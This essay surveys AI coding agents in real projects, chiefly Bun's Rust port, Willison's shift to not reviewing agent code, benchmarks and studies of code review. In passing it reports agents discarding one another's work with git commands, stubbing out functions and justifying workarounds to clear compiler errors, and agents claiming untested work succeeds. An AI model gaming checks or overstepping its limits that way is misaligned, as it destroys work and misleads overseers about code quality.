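Sumner wanted to end a long run of crashes and memory leaks. Many came from code that used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or forgot to free it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust frees most memory automatically. The Bun team had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the original code and the Rust port.

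### How Sumner split the work

Sumner wanted the Rust code to follow the Zig file by file rather than be redesigned, so that people could compare the two and the team would recognise its own code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up in a porting guide. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the guide was 600 lines long. One rule banned Rust's standard file and network functions, because Bun has its own. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table.

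For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that some code freed memory that an outside library was still using, although the code compiled and looked plausible.

Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the agents were undoing one another's work with git commands that shelve or discard changes. He had Claude add an instruction never to use those commands, then divided 64 agents among four working copies of the project. A written rule of this kind had not worked for Lemkin, but here a lapse would mainly have destroyed code that an agent could write again. Some of Bun's stress tests start about 10,000 processes. Those needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating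 system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### From 16,000 errors to a merge

At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In general, he changed the instructions that had produced a fault and left the agents to repair the code.

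Once Bun could start, the agents worked through the failing tests, and the number of failing test files in continuous integration fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged just over a million added lines. The suite makes almost 1.4 million checks on Linux, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The compiler and tests were sensors in Böckeler's sense, but these tests were older than the code they checked, so the agents could not build their own misunderstandings into them.

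The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That estimate is untested, and experiments by the research group METR have found that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Sumner also says the team would never have spent that year on a port, so the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and go on fixing its bugs.

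### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July, before the first stable release, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one). Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. Zig's `assert` runs that line in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves it out of the builds that users receive. In those builds, Bun stopped adding the file, which broke live reloading for some projects.

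Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had used 64 as a placeholder for a larger number and commented that the real value would come in a later phase. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Neither the reviewing agents nor the tests had stopped the regression.

A third regression involves UTF-16, which stores most characters in two bytes. In simplified form, the old program halves the number of bytes, rounds down and reads that many characters, while the new one divides the bytes into pairs and crashes if one is left over.

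| Bytes of text | Old program | New program | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Hi" | "Hi" | Yes |
| 6 | "Hi!" | "Hi!" | Yes |
| 5 | "Hi" (ignores the last byte) | Crash | No |

Both programs pass every test and would pass a million more with even lengths. In Bun itself, a file like the one in the third row crashed the whole process until the team went back to ignoring the extra byte. A port should preserve that behaviour because users may depend on it, even if it's debatable whether a program should silently drop a byte.

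The old program could have supplied the missing test case. If an engineer had run both versions on texts of random length, about half the texts would have had an odd number of bytes, and the difference would have appeared almost at once. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a developer who moved about 25,000 lines of code for the Ladybird browser to Rust and required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that runs both programs on the same inputs, generates further edge cases and uses mutation testing to check the tests.

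Sumner doesn't mention running a random comparison of this kind before the merge. Since then, his team has used fuzzing, running Bun's parsers on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The 100 billion runs have led to about 15 pull requests. Without a second program for comparison, though, fuzzing finds crashes more easily than wrong answers.

### GitHub's rebuild and the HTML parsers

GitHub took a more gradual route when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the project, describes the work in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that he estimated it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and that he thought a whole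 team would once have needed a year or two.

Toub's team moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way. If a release broke something, the team had far less new code to search than Sumner had after his single merge. Sumner had rejected moving the code piece by piece because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

GitHub, which sells Copilot, promoted the migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) admits to using a similar headline, but points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. He adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests. If they contained all the new code, they averaged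 over 6,000 lines each, far more than most people can review carefully in one sitting.

HTML parsers are a smaller and cleaner example. A parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements, and the html5lib tests pair thousands of inputs with the correct trees. The tests are stored as data, so a parser in any language can use them. Emil Stenström used agents and these tests to build JustHTML, a parser of about 3,000 lines of Python. Willison (2025), in *JustHTML is a fascinating example of vibe engineering in action*, quotes Stenström as saying that the agent did the typing while he did the thinking.

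Stenström spent months on JustHTML and started again several times. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes producing a JavaScript version in four and a half hours, starting from two prompts. That version passed 9,200 of the tests. Both had the tests, but Willison's agent also had a finished design to copy, which probably explains much of the difference, though a newer model may have helped too.

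Kyle Howells then made a Swift version that passed every test, but *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* reports that fuzzing still found inputs that crashed it. The tests also did not check speed. Willison (2025) quotes benchmarks in *swift-justhtml* in which the Swift parser took 1,313 milliseconds on a job that an established Rust parser finished in 303.

### The dispute over unread code

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made the sharpest criticism of the Bun port. He is not neutral, because Bun was Zig's best-known user and had donated $60,000 a year to Zig before the relationship broke down. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch the mistakes in a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when it had missed so many bugs in Bun's Zig code.

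Calling the port "unreviewed" is too strong, because Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and read much of the Rust beside the Zig. But reading every added line in 11 days would have meant reading more than 90,000 lines a day. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, not vibe coding, and cites the guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the tests. The process was careful, but Sumner accepted a great deal of code that no person had read, so "vibe coding" describes part of the port.

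Kelley is right that the tests could not catch everything, since they missed 19 regressions. A port can still be worthwhile if it removes more bugs than it adds. Many of the bugs the tests had missed in the Zig version were memory errors, which Rust's compiler checks for separately. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. This comparison favours the port, but it counts only known bugs, and the Zig version had been in use for years longer, which left more time to find its bugs.

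How much the compiler helps depends on how much of the code it can check. Rust programmers write `unsafe` around operations whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee, and Bun's new code contains the word about 13,000 times. Sumner replies that only about 4% of the code is inside `unsafe` blocks. Most are a single line, such as a call to a library written in C, and the Zig code had similar risks that weren't marked. These are good points, but a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the 4% understates how much of the code is at risk.

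In a Zig forum thread, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one commenter argued that the quoted cost did not cover a finished rewrite, because a traditional rewrite would have produced code that used Rust properly. Sumner also expects more refactoring, so the final cost will be higher. Security work also continued after the merge. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of one week's changes, lists fixes for 36 security issues but doesn't separate issues the port introduced from older ones.

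Anthropic benefits if readers conclude that its model can do a year's work in 11 days, and Kelley thinks Sumner's post reads like marketing. He also argues that some of the advertised gains did not need Rust. Sumner attributes Bun's 2% to 5% speedup to cross-language optimisation, which Kelley says Zig had always supported. Bun's smaller file size also came partly from work separate from the port. The release notes for Bun 1.4, the first stable Rust version, mention more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total covers everything since version 1.3.0, including releases still written in Zig.

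Outsiders have checked some of the claims. Prisma, a database company that runs a product on the Rust version, tested both versions with a script that exposed a memory leak. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096. Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in his installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the port had been running on users' machines since June. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change, which makes widespread breakage unlikely, at least in the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

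### Why a new feature takes longer

The Pragmatic Engineer thinks others can repeat the port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Many old systems lack such tests. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advert that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner exceeded the advert's rate, but on a program he had created himself and with more than a million automatic checks. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that an old repository no longer fully describes how its system behaves, because other teams rely on things that nobody recorded in it.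 An agent could therefore reproduce all the tested behaviour and still break something another team relies on.

A new feature may have no earlier behaviour to reproduce. When Bun 1.4 added a tool for controlling a web browser, somebody had to decide what its commands should be and what should happen when a page fails to load. Some new work does have a reference, because Bun aims to behave like Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime, and its developers can use Node's own tests. Engineer's Codex adds that a team may not know whether part of a new product needs to exist until people have tried it.

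The software entrepreneur Paul Dix thinks this objection undersells the port. Willison quotes him arguing that AI can produce and refine highly complex software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction". Most of Bun's verification system existed before Sumner started. A team making a new product has to build its own, as StrongDM did with its hidden scenarios. The team also has to decide what the software should do, and agents that write 1,300 lines a minute don't make people any faster at that.

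## Simon Willison's change of mind about reading agent-written code

Unlike Sumner, an engineer adding an ordinary feature usually has no older program to check the new code against, so the traditional safeguard is for someone to read it. Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, used to consider reading the code part of working professionally with agents. By May 2026 he no longer read all the agent-written code he put into production, and he felt guilty about it.

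### The practices Willison listed in 2025

In October 2025, "vibe coding" had a settled meaning, but its opposite had no name. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) proposed the title as that name, partly as a joke. In February 2026, he added a note that "agentic engineering" seemed to be becoming the preferred term.

Willison listed twelve practices that agents make more valuable. Good teams already followed many of them, such as automated tests, planning, documentation, version control, continuous integration and code review. Without tests, an agent may report that something works without having tried it, or break an unrelated feature without anyone noticing. Good documentation lets a model use one part of a program without reading all its code. Someone who reviews code quickly will get more from an agent than someone who would rather write it.

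The rest of the list is mostly about judgement. Engineers have to choose between possible solutions, give clear instructions and feedback, try the program by hand and look for edge cases. A place to preview features before release also helps. Engineers have to relearn how long work takes and develop an instinct for which tasks to give an agent and which to do themselves.

Willison concluded that "AI tools amplify existing expertise". If the agent types the code, the engineer is left to decide what to build, define success and check the result, which senior engineers already do. He expected checking to take a lot of time because he thought of agents as "weird digital interns who will absolutely cheat if you give them a chance".

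### What he admitted in May 2026

Seven months later, while talking about AI tools on a podcast, Willison realised that the two ways of working had begun to merge in his own projects. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026), he still calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" when other people will use the software. But as agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reviewing every line they write, "even for my production level stuff".

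Willison's example is a JSON API endpoint, an address where one program can request data from another in a standard text format. If he asks Claude Code for an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, he expects it to get the code, tests and documentation right. He doesn't read the code, and he wonders whether using it is responsible.

Willison defends the habit by recalling his time managing engineers at larger organisations. If another team provided a service for resizing images, he would read its documentation and start using it. He would look at the source code only if the service was slow or seemed to have bugs. He has begun to treat agents the same way, as a "semi-black box".

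Willison's argument has two premises. The first is that agents have repeatedly done routine tasks correctly. The second is that engineers can responsibly depend on code they haven't read if its producer has a good record and they are ready to investigate when something goes wrong.

The new habit conflicts with the October list's item on code review, but it follows from the item on developing an instinct for what to hand over to agents. Willison had written that this instinct would keep changing as models improved. He still decides task by task whether to review the code, unlike the teams that stopped requiring human review for a whole product.

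Willison calls the danger of this habit "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to accept a risky practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Every time an agent writes good code without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If Willison had read 50 endpoints and found them all correct, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, because an agent with that rate would have nearly a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. Once he stops reading the code, the evidence gets worse, because he learns only about failures with visible effects, such as crashes. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

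### Is an agent like another team?

Willison himself identifies the main weakness in his comparison, which is that a team of people can build a reputation and has a reason to protect it, whereas Claude Code can't take responsibility for what it has done. In the Hacker News thread *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, one programmer called this the most important part of the post, because a model has no pride in its work and no sense of owning it. Another argued that organisations need to keep track of who is accountable for each piece of output.

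One commenter questioned whether Claude Code lacks a professional reputation. It has one in the sense that engineers compare products, and Anthropic loses customers if its model gets worse. But the engineer who merged a particular endpoint into a customer's product is responsible for it, not Anthropic.

The comparison has other problems. Somebody on the image team presumably knows how the service works and can answer questions at short notice, while nobody may have read the agent's endpoint. Other teams have probably used the image service already and run into its worst faults. The service also only takes in and returns images, whereas the endpoint can query the company's database. Limiting what the agent's code can access would make it more like the image service. One commenter on Hacker News said they could imagine leaving more changes unread if the software guaranteed that the new code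 couldn't reach the internet and could exchange only certain kinds of data with named services.

Willison partly makes up for the lack of history by giving more weight to use. He can now produce a project with a hundred commits, a polished introduction and thorough tests in half an hour, and says he can't tell by looking whether it is as good as one made with care. So he would rather have a vibe-coded tool that its maker has used every day for two weeks than one nobody has tried. This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it doesn't settle whether to release new code, because somebody has to be the first user. Two weeks of normal use are also unlikely to reveal flaws an attacker could exploit.

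### What a score of 49.1% means

The premise about reliability seems hard to reconcile with a benchmark from October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes programming tasks designed to measure whether open-source maintainers would merge a model's changes. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison is Anthropic's, and Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon.

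*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version's method, which the second largely keeps. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote a list of criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are "blockers", faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, and others cover qualities such as readability. A change with any blocker scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted share of the available points. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the repair hasn't detected the bug.

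A change can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share that cleared them all must be at least 49.1%. The 49.1% is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If the changes that cleared every blocker earned 90% of the points on average, they would make up about 55% of all changes, and a large minority would still have failed.

Some of the code that failed would have worked for users. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would be saved, so the maintainer had made this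 a blocker.

The second version is harder. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. The tasks also leave more for the agent to infer. For example, the request may mention a bug in one place when similar code elsewhere has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says its experience with Devin shows that models still struggle with unstated constraints.

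Willison's account and the benchmark's results can both be accurate because they cover different work. His endpoint is a small, familiar job in a project he knows. The benchmark uses difficult tasks from other people's projects, with some requirements deliberately left unstated. An agent could get nearly every endpoint right and still fail many of these tasks. The standard also differs, because Willison mainly cares whether the endpoint works, while a maintainer also has to keep working with the code.

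That second difference appeared on older, easier tests. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real bug reports. The changes came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

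### Which tasks are routine?

This explanation helps Willison only if he can recognise a routine task before reading the code. Hacker News commenter jwpapi objected that even an endpoint involves many decisions, including what to call it, how to handle errors, which existing code to reuse and whether the query is efficient. They argued that someone who has already made those decisions can write the endpoint faster than they can explain it to Claude Code.

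A simple endpoint can also lack an essential security check. Suppose an online shop wants an endpoint that returns an order when given its number. The agent writes the query and a test showing that order 1042 comes back correctly. The code does what the request described, but if it never checks who is asking, a customer can change the number to 1043 and read a stranger's name and address. The request didn't say that customers should see only their own orders because everyone at the shop took that for granted.

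Another commenter, overgard, described a real mistake of this kind. They had asked Claude for a "configurable" limit on a product's free trial, meaning a number they could change in the code. Claude put the limit in the settings panel, where anyone on the trial could have raised it. Overgard caught the mistake before release.

Several commenters argued about how much work review takes. One had marked mathematics homework at university and found that perfect answers took almost no time to mark. This person asked why Willison wouldn't spend two minutes confirming the endpoint is right if he is already sure of it. Another replied to the post that agents' errors have become subtler, and that plausible code is more tiring to review than obviously bad code. I think this weakens the comparison with marking, because a marker already knows the correct answer, while someone reviewing the order endpoint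 has to notice that a line is missing.

The most useful reply came from a commenter who had learned from their father, a manager of construction crews, to think about which corners to cut. They would leave mechanical code unread if a model had consistently got it right, but would always read code that signs login tokens. Böckeler's three questions about likelihood, harm and visibility lead to a similar rule. A mistake in the order endpoint may be unlikely, but it would be serious and hard to notice, so someone should read that code.

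### What professionals did in 2025

Willison was describing only his own habits. Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied a larger group in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Between August and October 2025, around the time Willison published his list, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks of their own choosing, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 other developers. All participants had at least three years of professional experience.

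Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three did not necessarily read the code, but they tested the results and watched what the agent did, and two of them stopped it from installing packages. The last wrote his own code and used the agent mainly for explanations. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, though even the three who may not have read the code supervised the agent closely.

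Those three were all working on unfamiliar tasks, while the nine who read everything were working within their expertise. Willison instead skips reading the code he understands best. His approach seems safer, because someone new to a field can't easily judge which tasks are routine.

The developers also kept the agent's tasks small. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never gave the agent more than six at once, and the median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. An engineer who works this way has much less code to read at a time.

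In the survey, 33 people said simple tasks were suitable for agents and one said they were unsuitable. Three considered complex tasks suitable and 16 unsuitable, while two considered business logic or work that needs specialist knowledge suitable and 15 unsuitable. Five people thought agents could produce code that needed no changes or checks, and 23 thought they couldn't. The counts don't add up to 99 because they include only people who raised each subject. They fit the explanation for the benchmark results, since developers trusted agents much more with simple tasks than with the others.

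Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of those invited replied. That probably favoured AI enthusiasts, which makes their caution more striking. But the 13 developers knew that researchers were watching and may have reviewed more carefully than usual. The study also covers only one autumn, when participants were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so it can't show how many developers have since changed their habits as Willison did. One commenter on Hacker News had moved from checking every line to checking only the tricky parts, and didn't know whether that was "ok or just lazy".

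### What people understand of code they didn't write

Reviewers find a program's mistakes, but they also learn how it works. Willison plans to investigate unread code when it causes trouble, which will be harder if he has no idea how it works. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) measured this effect in an experiment. It analysed the work of 54 computer science students at two American universities, who each had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn.

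Half the students had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot with no access to their code that gave only short explanations and generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of their code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, which they couldn't look at apart from snippets in the questions.

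The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately but understood the code less well. The overall difference in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. It varied greatly by type of question:

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
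| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The biggest gap is partly due to memory, since people recognise what they have typed. The gap on the purpose of the code is more worrying. But the groups were almost equal on the last kind of question, which is perhaps the closest to what an engineer needs to know before making a repair. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved.

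The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. The agent group did about four percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A statistical model suggests that starting with better code helped the agent group about as much as understanding it less hurt them. So for a small game, leaving the code to an agent didn't make the next change measurably harder. This may not be true of the comprehension debt of a team with a large product.

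Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. These groups had only seven and six people, and the first group already knew more about web programming. The first group still scored below the chatbot group's average, so reviewing code may not teach people as much as writing it.

The results also complicate Willison's claim that AI amplifies expertise. Students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games when they used a chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference among agent users, because nearly all of them did well. On a harder task, the stronger students might have done better than the others even with an agent. Prior knowledge did predict comprehension in both groups.

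Students working for course credit on a game they will never maintain have little reason to study its code, and GPT-4.1 was an old model by July 2026. A closer test of Willison's habit would use experienced engineers, code they considered routine, and a fault that appeared months after they merged the code.

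## What 3,100 practitioner texts say about code review

Willison decides for himself which endpoints to read. On a team, that decision also depends on how many changes are waiting, who is free to check them and what the rules require. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026), Agarwal, Miller and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to work out how these factors affect one another. They began with GitHub records but found that they could draw opposite conclusions from the same data depending on how they counted, so they built a theory from what engineers had written about code review.

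### How the researchers built the theory

The researchers collected 38,709 documents: 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles, including engineering blogs, company write-ups and trade journalism. They paired each web search with one for the opposite view, such as how AI is changing review and why review has stayed the same. A language model removed documents that were not really about reviewing code. The researchers then kept only those from 2025 and 2026, about 9,100, and randomly sampled 3,100 of them.

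Three versions of a model labelled the claims in each text and attached a word-for-word quotation to every label. One version had neutral instructions, one looked for ways AI could weaken review, and one looked for ways AI could strengthen it. They produced 4,838 labels from 2,669 texts, so about 430 of the 3,100 texts received no labels.

The researchers worked out the theory themselves, using a model to search the quotations. They had also tried having a model extract the causal claims, but many of the 15,029 statements it produced were shallow or repetitive. Their own theory has 26 constructs (factors such as a reviewer's workload) and 67 relationships, each a claim that one factor raises or lowers another. Practitioners disagree about the direction of three of the relationships.

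Much of the work was separating ideas that engineers conflate. The researchers later split one construct, "review rigor", into four: how much attention a reviewer pays (depth), how well they catch faults (effectiveness), how quickly they work (efficiency) and how skilled they are. An approval after two minutes may come from an expert who knows the code or from a tired colleague who skimmed it, and review times don't show which.

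Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated. It shows what practitioners believe, and a language model may have written some of the texts. The researchers hope that using thousands of independent sources reduces the influence of vendors, but many such sources repeat one another. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, studied 470 pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in changes co-written by AI. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, repeats this figure with a warning about the company's interests. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) also lists it among its key takeaways, so a reader could easily take these for separate findings.

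### Why reviewers read less

Most accounts start with the number of changes to review. Suppose an engineer spends five hours a week reviewing ten changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. If agents triple the number of changes, that falls to ten minutes. The engineer can skim, or spend more time on review and less on writing code. The theory links both responses to worse review. Skimming lets more faults through, and long hours of review tire the engineer, who loses motivation and ends up skimming too.

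Reviewers are more tempted to skim polished code. A person who doesn't understand a problem often writes clumsy code, which alerts the reviewer. Agents write tidy code whether or not it is correct, so "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", according to one text in the sample. But engineers who have seen an agent give different answers to the same request tend to be more sceptical and read its code more closely, which takes longer but catches more errors.

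Reviewers also need to know what a change is meant to do. Suppose a program now retries a failed payment three times. A colleague might explain that the bank blocks a card after a fourth attempt. If an agent chose the number, there may be nobody to ask, and the reviewer has to look up the bank's rules before judging the code. According to the theory, not knowing the intent slows review, causes even diligent reviewers to miss more faults, and makes the work less rewarding. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study, from before coding agents, in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change.

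Osmani thinks better tools could recover much of the missing intent. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, but the tools usually discard it. He wants the agent to attach a log to each pull request, stating what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out. The log would be most useful if written during the work, since later explanations, like those Lemkin received, are poor evidence. Even a good log would explain only how the agent approached the task, so somebody would still have to judge whether the task was worth doing.

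Shallow review also makes later reviews harder, because an engineer who skims the payment change doesn't learn how payments work. In the theory, this comprehension debt is part of a loop in which shallow review weakens the skill and knowledge that later review depends on. Engineers who spend less time programming may also lose the ability to judge other people's code. Even careful reviewers can build up comprehension debt if they check only the goals and overall design and leave the individual lines to a program.

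This loop would be the most serious consequence in the theory, but there is little evidence that it exists. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who had used an agent understood their code less well than the other students but added the next features about as successfully.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

Volume is a particular problem for open-source projects, because strangers can send them as much work as they like. Pi is an open-source framework for coding agents, and its developers use it to build Pi itself. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026), one of those developers, complains about bug reports that people have passed through a model before submitting. The reports contain a real observation, such as a crash, but the model adds a confident and usually wrong diagnosis, guesses about how to reproduce the fault, and suggested fixes. Ronacher would rather receive just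 the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error.

A wrong diagnosis in a bug report can mislead agents as well as people. When Ronacher gives Pi a bug report, it tends to treat the diagnosis as evidence and follow it. His standard prompt includes "Do not trust analysis written in the issue", but this only partly works, because the report has already turned one narrow observation into a long list of theories.

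The Pi project automatically closes every report and pull request from people its maintainers haven't approved, and the maintainers reopen the ones worth pursuing. Over 90 days, outsiders submitted 3,145 items, and the project automatically closed 2,504. The closed items included 714 pull requests, of which the maintainers eventually merged 60, or about 8%. Ronacher says a significant fraction of the submissions were clearly written with AI, but he doesn't count them or give a merge rate from before coding agents, so the 8% doesn't measure how much worse submissions have become.

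Other projects have changed their rules. Willison reports that the database project SQLite "does not accept agentic code", but does accept bug reports from agents if they include a test case that reproduces the fault. So many AI-generated reports arrived on its forum that the project moved them to a separate one. Xu, Medappa and Tunc recount in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) that the cURL project, which makes a data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated ones.

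### Should people still review code?

Osmani argues that review has become the main constraint on software development. Senior engineers could once read code faster than juniors could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it, but agents now write code faster than seniors can read it. Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, which sells a way to relieve this bottleneck, says companies used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code because engineers' time was expensive. Now "review is the only gate left", he told VentureBeat for Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026).

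Others want to end mandatory human review. Agarwal and colleagues cite an article titled *How to Kill the Code Review*, and the teams led by Lopopolo and McCarthy have already stopped requiring people to read code before a merge. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone, merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated gate checks the code they produce. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone working alone with no old system to maintain, but expects trouble if a team with many users copies it.

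Another argument for human review is that it teaches people about the code. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani writes that teams use review to build shared context and ownership. One text in the Carnegie Mellon sample says that a senior engineer's discussion with a junior in one pull request shapes the next twenty pull requests the junior writes. Replacing human reviewers with AI would end those discussions, even if the AI caught every bug.

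These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them use review for different purposes. If review only has to catch faults, a good enough program could do it. A team that also relies on review to spread knowledge would need another way to do that, such as the daily 45-minute meeting Lopopolo's team holds. Mario Zechner, Pi's creator, would rather slow the agents down. He argues that a person can introduce only so many mistakes in a day, while a group of agents has no such limit.

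### AI reviewers

The theory distinguishes AI that helps a person review code from AI that replaces the person. According to the theory, replacing people gets more changes through review sooner. Practitioners disagree about whether the resulting code is better and whether it is more secure, and these are two of the three disputed relationships.

Some texts in the sample say AI reviewers catch real faults, including security flaws that span several files. Others say AI reviewers comment on style, miss faults that appear only under heavy use and flag safe code. Reported detection rates also differ. One text says CodeRabbit finds about 82% of planted bugs, but Osmani cites a benchmark in which it caught 44% and a competitor, Greptile, caught 82%. Both CodeRabbit figures may be accurate for the bugs in each test, and Osmani sensibly advises teams to measure the tools on their own code.

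Osmani puts more weight on a trial by an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 real pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one of the four. He concludes that different tools find different faults, so a team with a lot at stake should run two. On average, each tool flagged only about a quarter of the places, so if most of the warnings were right, a team relying on any one tool would have missed most of the faults.

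Agarwal and colleagues say the effect on quality depends on how capable the automated reviewer is. It must also depend on what the tool replaces. Osmani reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Even a mediocre AI reviewer could help where people would otherwise approve code after a glance, but it could do harm if it replaced an expert who would have read the code. Osmani also warns that AI reviewers rarely notice unwritten requirements.

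AI review doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with 1,902 who did not. Those who used it went on to handle about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human contributors sent more changes than those in the comparison group in the first month but fewer after that, while bots kept sending more. When Copilot was involved, human changes were merged slightly faster and bot changes more slowly.

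Most of these bots were older programs that follow fixed rules, and only 13 of the 119 were coding agents. Maintainers also weren't randomly assigned the AI reviewer, and some may have turned it on because they expected a busy period, which would make the extra work a cause of adoption rather than a result.

### Sorting changes by risk

If people can't read all the code, a team needs a rule for what they will read. The last disputed relationship in the theory is whether such rules make changes wait longer.

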